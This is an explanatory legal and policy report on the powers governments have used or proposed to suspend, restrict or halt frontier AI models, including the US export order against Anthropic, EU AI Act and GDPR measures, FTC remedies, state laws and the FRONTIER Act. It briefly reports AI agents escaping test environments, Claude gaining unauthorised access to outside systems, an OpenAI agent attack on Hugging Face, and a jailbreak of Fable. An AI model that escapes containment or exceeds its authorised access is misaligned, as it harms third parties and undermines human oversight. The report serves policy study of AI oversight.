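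On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick cited in return: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may bring the requirement back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". The letter gave no criteria for that decision and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, so it is not neutral, but the wording it quotes supports its criticism.

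Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant share of compute for their research. No statute required any of this. Commerce lifted a licence requirement in exchange for promises, and so got conditions that it might have had no power to impose directly.

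The export order probably influenced other developers too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers because the government had asked it to. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for sharing new models with the government and disclaimed mandatory licensing. But a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that did not, and that the industry now knew this.

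### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's order assumed that Anthropic exports a model when a foreigner sends it a question and gets an answer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) separates three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the answers and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so a control on weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees with access to them, but hardly any customers.

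The models' answers might count as technology, which the rules define to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Working attack code could qualify. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified which controlled items the models were needed for. He also restricted every use of the models, including uses unrelated to hacking.

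The remaining question is whether access to a model counts as an export, and the department's own past positions weaken its case. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule requires a release to reveal the underlying technology, so potential access alone is not enough. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power, but legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that already exists, so the advisory opinions are better evidence.

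Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because users can distill the model by training a new one on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this with Claude. The Harvard essay answers that a skilled person can also laboriously work back to a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. Distillation also doesn't fit this order well as a reason, since Amazon's report was about somebody using Fable to find software flaws, which doesn't require copying the model.

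The same essay suggests that Anthropic could also invoke an exception for software that its owner has widely disseminated. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about access, because if customers who send questions to Fable receive no software, Anthropic has hardly disseminated any to them. A challenger could still plead both, since either would defeat the order.

### Whether the power reaches ordinary users

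Is-informed letters usually concern weapons of mass destruction or military customers. Lutnick relied instead on a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Because the rule uses the word "diverted," the government does not have to prove that Chinese spies were already using Fable, and it can restrict exports to a friendly country if someone there might pass the item on. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the concern a factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The rule names particular countries, which would serve little purpose if Commerce could use it to restrict everyone outside the United States.

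Lutnick's other ground was the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, including "by informing a person that a license is required for export" (FindLaw). Those controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

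Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that licences do. That may be right for an ordinary letter, but this section seems to require identification first. The government's best argument is that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for months of consultation, but its critics have the clearer reading of the text.

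In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export attorney Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive, since export law has always covered intangible technology and a cautious official would stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter and the provisions it cited. After Bloomberg published it, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Because he commented later, his view deserves more weight on whether those provisions fit. Rozenshtein's point that Commerce can create licensing requirements by letter still holds.

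### Why no court decided

People who think a federal agency has broken the law normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. But the U.S. Code exempts almost everything Commerce does under the export-control statute from that Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. An older study by ACUS, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, concluded that a similar exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

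Courts can still hear constitutional claims, as they did when Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules on encryption, and they can stop an agency that has clearly exceeded its statute. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit reviewed a Commerce export penalty to check whether the agency had done so, although the law at the time made the decision final. Claims that an agency exceeded its statute seldom succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass. A judge would therefore probably refuse to decide whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order, but might decide whether using a hosted model is an export.

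Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, tried to get that decision. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its programmers, Canadians working from Canada, lost access to the model. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asked the judge to cancel the order, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded the 2018 Act and that Fable's output was informational material, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

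Anthropic never sued over the order, although it was already suing over the Pentagon's supply chain risk label. It was preparing to go public and probably preferred to negotiate the models' return within weeks rather than wait months for a ruling. As a result, nobody knows whether the order was lawful, and the next developer to receive such a letter could still raise all of these arguments.

That developer might also claim retaliation, and the exemption from ordinary review would not block the claim. Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had ordered the Pentagon's label, publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Both facts would have helped Anthropic. The government could answer that the warning came from Amazon and that Lutnick lifted the order within three weeks.

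### What export law can and cannot halt

The June order stopped Anthropic from serving two models and restricted their internal use, since its foreign employees could not access them without a licence. It did not forbid training, but a similar letter could slow training a great deal if it covered a new model's weights from the start, because many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

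Export law would be of little use against a model whose weights the developer has already published, because the exception for widely disseminated software would probably apply. Export law works best against a model that one American company keeps on its own servers and sells to customers whose nationality the company does not know.

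## Statutes that let regulators suspend or restrict a model

Howard Lutnick had to use an export law to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Some statutes give regulators a more direct way to restrict an AI service. The European Union's AI Act has a power written for general-purpose models, though nobody has used it yet. Regulators have used data protection law, which has little to do with AI safety, to stop chatbots in whole countries and to keep people's data out of training. The American statutes on frontier AI mostly provide for penalties.

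### From a request for information to a recall

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere (amended wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work.

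The AI Office usually starts with informal talks, which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". If talks are not enough, the Commission can request documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can then examine the model if the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows evaluators to demand the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and any access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off its logging so that it cannot see what the evaluators try.

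Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Roughly, withdrawal ends further supply, and a recall also disables what customers already have. The Commission may request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". It is odd that the harsher measure has the looser condition, but the EU's courts would probably still require solid evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

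The company also has procedural rights. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex, refers to the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement, which require an authority to give its reasons and normally to allow a company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, the authority can act before hearing from the company.

### How much force a request has

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's 2026 revenue, a fine imposed on it in 2027 could exceed $1 billion. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

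Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are "the height" of its powers. His first claim is hard to reconcile with Article 93, which expressly mentions restriction. His second is stronger, because the Commission cannot switch off a model and has to rely on the fine. In theory, a developer could pay the fine and keep offering the model. That would probably be a bad choice for a large developer, since the Commission could open a new case if the developer still refused to comply, and European customers might not want to depend on a model that the Commission had told its maker to withdraw.

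Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation goes further than Article 93. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

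This power is the closest thing in Europe to Lutnick's letter, but its legal basis could be challenged. The AI Act required the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but did not expressly direct it to create a power to issue emergency orders. Under EU law, an implementing act may not add essential elements to the statute it implements. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows a withdrawal and that the regulation only allows it sooner. Article 101 lists the refusal of an Article 93 request as a ground for a fine but does not mention interim measures, so the Commission would have to base any fine for defying them on the underlying breach.

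A company could challenge either kind of measure before the EU's courts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the passage that makes all Commission decisions under the Act reviewable by the Court of Justice. A challenge does not suspend the decision unless the judges grant a separate request for suspension. Any measure would apply only to the EU market, so a developer could block users there and continue to serve everyone else.

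### The dispute over models still in testing

By early October the Commission had sent over 30 requests for information to AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, spoke in Dublin on 14 October about those covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), one question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

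The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerns Claude's unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that Irregular, which was running the tests with Anthropic, had misconfigured the environment and left Claude with real internet access. Both developers had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. KultureGeek gives 24 November as the date for their replies to the formal requests.

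Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though this could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. So the Commission had used the first of its powers and was, at most, about to open a case that could end in a fine, and nobody had reported a plan to request a withdrawal.

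The companies have a serious defence because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both sets of incidents happened in testing. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), also excludes models used "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" before their release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Scannell as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has entered service because it escaped.

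The Commission has given several answers that don't quite match. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, put it more broadly in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying enforcement can begin in the testing phase if a loss of control affects the internal market. The Commission also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market.

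The last argument would give the Commission the most power, since every frontier developer uses its models internally before release. But Recital 97 also says that a model is not on the market if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes the code for its commercial products could have trouble meeting that condition. A developer whose model has only ever run in a security test seems to have a stronger case for meeting it.

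The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the incidents may not count as such testing, even though Hugging Face's servers were real. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission may have a stronger case under a theory that Bloomberg's sources described, which treats the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A judge would still have to accept that the duty to assess risk applies to research.

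Politicians who negotiated the Act disagree about whether it needs changing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, told MLex that Parliament should update the law if the exemption covers escaped agents. Brando Benifei, the lead negotiator, told Soares that the Commission has the powers it needs. But he and three colleagues have complained that current rules do not cover the development phase. He also worries about staffing at the AI Office, which has around 125 employees.

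Even if the Commission wins this argument, the restrictions in Article 93 concern the market, and a company cannot withdraw a model it has not released, so the Commission would have to ask for risk reduction instead. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the Commission could restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problems. A developer could also offer commitments, such as not resuming a training run before an outside audit, and the Commission could make them binding by decision. A binding commitment of that kind would halt training under EU law, but only with the developer's agreement.

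### Data protection orders against chatbots

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal data, so it applies to almost any chatbot. Article 58 lets a national regulator impose a temporary or permanent limit on processing personal data, including a ban.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data and objected that the company did not check users' ages. The Garante's president issued the emergency order alone, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April. The order covered only the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer someone without processing their data, so OpenAI blocked access from the whole country, as IRIS Legal Observations records.

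After a video meeting with OpenAI on 5 April, the regulator agreed in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) to suspend the ban if the company met seven conditions by 30 April. The conditions included a notice explaining how OpenAI used people's data for training, a way to object to that use, a new legal basis for it and an age check. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after about four weeks.

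Italy later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* explains that the judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, after OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary, so Italy no longer had authority when it issued the fine that November. The ban predated this change and was not at issue. Italy could not impose a similar ban as easily today. The GDPR still lets any national regulator take urgent measures on its own territory, but for no more than three months, and longer measures are mainly for Ireland to decide.

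DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, had no such protection. When the Garante asked what data it collected, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante banned it from processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ban can do little about the model weights DeepSeek has published. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 on the regulator's advice, and downloads resumed in late April.

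The Garante has since used the same power against smaller services, such as Clothoff, an app for making fake nude images, in October 2025.

### Data protection orders against training

Regulators have also stopped companies from training on particular data. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The regulator relied on an Irish statute that lets it seek an urgent court order to suspend processing. Within days, before the judge had ruled, X agreed to stop using posts collected between May and August 2024, and it made that promise permanent in September. In April 2025 the regulator opened a new inquiry into Grok's training on European posts, so the earlier case had not settled whether X may use them.

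Meta paused similar plans in June 2024 after talks with the same regulator, without a court case. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices and a better way for users to object. That month a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the judges refused because, on a preliminary assessment, they thought Meta was complying with the law.

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection regulator ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, citing an imminent risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair. It set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. The fine was trivial for Meta, but the company complied and also switched off some AI features in Brazil. The regulator lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier to object.

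None of these cases stopped a training run itself, and X and Meta could continue to train on other data. European regulators may have a stronger remedy, since their joint board advised in December 2024 that they could order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. Nobody knows whether courts would uphold such an order. As the Cross-Border Data Forum points out, the only final decision against a company over the launch of generative AI in Europe was Italy's fine, which no longer stands. The regulators got most of their results quickly and by agreement, because the companies wanted to return to the market more than they wanted a ruling.

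### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC has no statute specific to AI models, so it relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency can bring a case before its own judge and order the company to stop, a process that usually takes a year or more. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction under section 13(b), which sets an easier test than the usual one.

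Two federal appeals court rulings would help a developer resist the FTC. In 2019 the Third Circuit held that the FTC can use section 13(b) only if a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and that a past violation that might recur is not enough. If the FTC sued over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could cite its training pause in response. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order that told a medical laboratory to make its data security reasonable, because the order did not say what the company had to do. An order to make a model "safe" would have the same defect.

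The FTC is better known for making companies delete models. It first did so in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the algorithms it had built from that data. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures, and in 2022 WW International agreed to a similar deletion over its Kurbo app. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition to watch shoppers, after its system had wrongly flagged people as shoplifters. No court ruled on the remedy in any of these cases, because Cambridge Analytica was insolvent and did not defend itself, and the other companies settled.

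A frontier developer would probably fight an order to delete its model. Deletion makes sense when a model was trained on little besides the misused data, as with a facial recognition model trained on one app's photos. If the misused data were a tiny part of what a frontier model learned from, a judge might well find deletion excessive. The developer could also argue that deletion punishes past conduct. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) does not let the FTC recover money for consumers, partly because injunctions address future conduct.

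The FTC can also reverse its restrictions. In a 2024 settlement, the writing service Rytr agreed to stop offering an AI tool that generated product reviews. The agency, under new leadership, set aside the resulting order in December 2025, saying that it burdened AI innovation.

According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC confirmed at the end of September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and on 14 October it demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios later reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands require the companies to provide evidence but do not restrict what they do with their models. The outcome of the investigation is still uncertain. An earlier FTC investigation of OpenAI, which began in 2023, produced no public complaint in the two years that followed.

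### Penalties in California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let any official block a release, suspend a model or stop training.

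The attorney general might still get an order under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions against "unlawful" practices, probably including violations of SB 53. A judge could then order a developer to publish a missing report, and perhaps not to release the model until it has, since the report is due by the day of release. The developer could end that halt by publishing the report. An order based on a developer's failure to follow its own safety plan could last longer, particularly if the plan included a promise not to release a model above some level of risk.

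SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely copies SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have been the first American statute to ban dangerous releases outright. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators removed that ban in negotiations. New York's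 attorney general can separately ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law, much as in California.

### The emergency statutes

People sometimes assume that a president could stop AI development under emergency powers. The two statutes they mention most are a poor fit.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president secure production for national defence by requiring companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' and by allocating materials, services and facilities. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude relied on this kind of power. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act's information-gathering provisions that required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

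The allocation power in the Defense Production Act could hurt a developer indirectly. If the government told a cloud company to reserve a large cluster for military work, the developer renting it would lose its training run, and the Act would shield the cloud company from damages claims. But the government would have to need the chips for national defence, and the Act restricts the use of this power to control the general distribution of goods in the civilian market. A president who took the chips only to leave them idle would be using the Act against its purpose of supporting production, and the steel seizure case shows how judges may treat a president who exceeds what Congress has allowed.

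The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) allows the president to block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The department could take similar action against a Chinese chatbot.

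A chatbot's maker would have a good precedent for challenging a ban under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). When President Trump tried to use the act to ban TikTok in 2020, two federal judges blocked him because Congress had exempted personal communications and informational materials. Later action against TikTok therefore required a new law from Congress.

To use IEEPA against an American developer, the president would first need a foreign interest in the property. Judges have read that requirement broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners were to benefit from them. A developer's foreign shareholders or customers might therefore be enough to let the president block some of its transactions. But the threat must also come largely from abroad, which would be hard to show for a model that Americans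 built in California. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs is another reason for caution, because the Court declined to find so large a power in general words.

### How the powers compare

Of these powers, only a data protection ban has taken effect against a large AI service nearly as quickly as the June export letter did.

| Power | Who decides | How fast | On what finding | Appeal |
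|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 request | European Commission | Probably months | Measure is necessary and appropriate | EU courts |
| AI Act, interim measure | European Commission | Possibly days | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | EU courts |
| GDPR ban on processing | National regulator | Immediately | Apparent breach of data protection law | National courts |
| FTC injunction | Federal judge | Weeks for a preliminary order | Likely violation, and order is in the public interest | Federal appeals court |
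| SB 53 and RAISE Act penalties | State judge, if the attorney general sues | Months or years | Failure to publish, report or follow a safety plan | State appeals courts |
| IEEPA order | US president | Immediately | Emergency with a largely foreign source | Federal courts, which defer on the emergency itself |

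## Bills and proposals for a moratorium or a power to block release

No current American statute lets an official suspend a frontier model because it is dangerous. Several bills in Congress would create that power, and others would ban some AI development. The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

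### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. The power would apply to any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer's revenue.

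The secretary could start with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary decided there was no time. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but would have to make a new finding each time.

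Under this bill, no court could review the evidence for a provisional order until a final order replaced it. Howard Lutnick's export order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, so a similar halt under the bill could begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence. There is an exception for claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority, is unconstitutional, but it may not cover a developer that accepts the law and says the secretary is using it as punishment. Once an order was final, the federal trial court in Washington could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and the D.C. Circuit would hear appeals. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

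Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to 10 years in prison. A judge would have to order compliance even without proof of irreparable harm, which is the kind of clear exemption the Supreme Court asked for in the Starbucks case. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer evade it, so a compute provider that kept running a suspended model would risk the same penalties. By default, the order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

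The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any power other than Section 8 to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if they tried. This might not prevent another export letter, though. Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of Anthropic's models, and a future secretary could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

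### What a verifier's finding would lead to

The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the verifier's recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry them out.

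The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports, could sue for penalties and for an injunction "ensuring compliance with the provisions of this section". Those provisions cover hiring a verifier, giving it access, answering its reports and publishing them. None forbids the release of a model that the verifier considers unsafe, so an attorney general could not ask a court to block a release on that finding alone. A verifier that thinks the danger is imminent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act.

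An attorney general might have more success under section 4, which requires large developers to write a safety framework and comply with it. That section also authorises injunctions, so if a developer's framework ruled out releasing a model above some level of risk, a judge could order the developer to comply. The evidence would probably come from a separate annual audit of whether the developer followed its framework. As under California's SB 53, much would depend on what the developer had promised, although federal regulations would set minimum contents for the framework.

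Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the verifier model and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026).

The bill would let Commerce demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether the developer had made the recommended corrections. But it does not expressly let the department force the developer to make them without an emergency order.

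### Where the bill stands

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Trahan was already rewriting it. Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

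They differ over state law. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This could affect Florida's suit against OpenAI, because a rule requiring developers to get outside approval before building a model falls within the forbidden subjects. Florida would answer that it is enforcing a general consumer law, which the bill does not restrict. Trahan's version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

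Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) finds no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain.

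### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, wants a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, passed before then. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security could order a company to slow a system down or turn it off. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

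The Hugging Face attack that prompted the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The system must also have cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Unless "system" means a whole product line such as ChatGPT, the bill could leave a new model uncovered for its first months.

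### Voluntary review and Anthropic's proposals

Trump's executive order of June 2026 gives nobody the power to block a release. It asks some developers to let the government review their frontier models for 30 days before release, according to Mitchell, in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Roll Call (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. A developer can decline a review, or release the model after an unfavourable one. Officials who object must use some other legal authority, as Lutnick did ten days after Trump signed the order. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, which is also voluntary and relies mostly on internal and external safety audits.

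Anthropic has asked for binding rules, and its June framework included a government power to block models. The framework used thresholds for training compute and revenue to limit which developers the rules covered. A revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has nothing on sale yet. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem in its emergency power by counting only computing operations.

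Amodei set out a longer plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Unlike the other powers, the wait would not depend on a finding of danger. Every sufficiently large advance would trigger it, so officials would not have to prove anything about a particular model within days. It would also apply to internal use, which outsiders can hardly observe. That is presumably one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. But someone would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and the nonprofits suing in San Francisco face the same difficulty with "more capable".

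### Bans on superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill under which Congress itself would impose the halt. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

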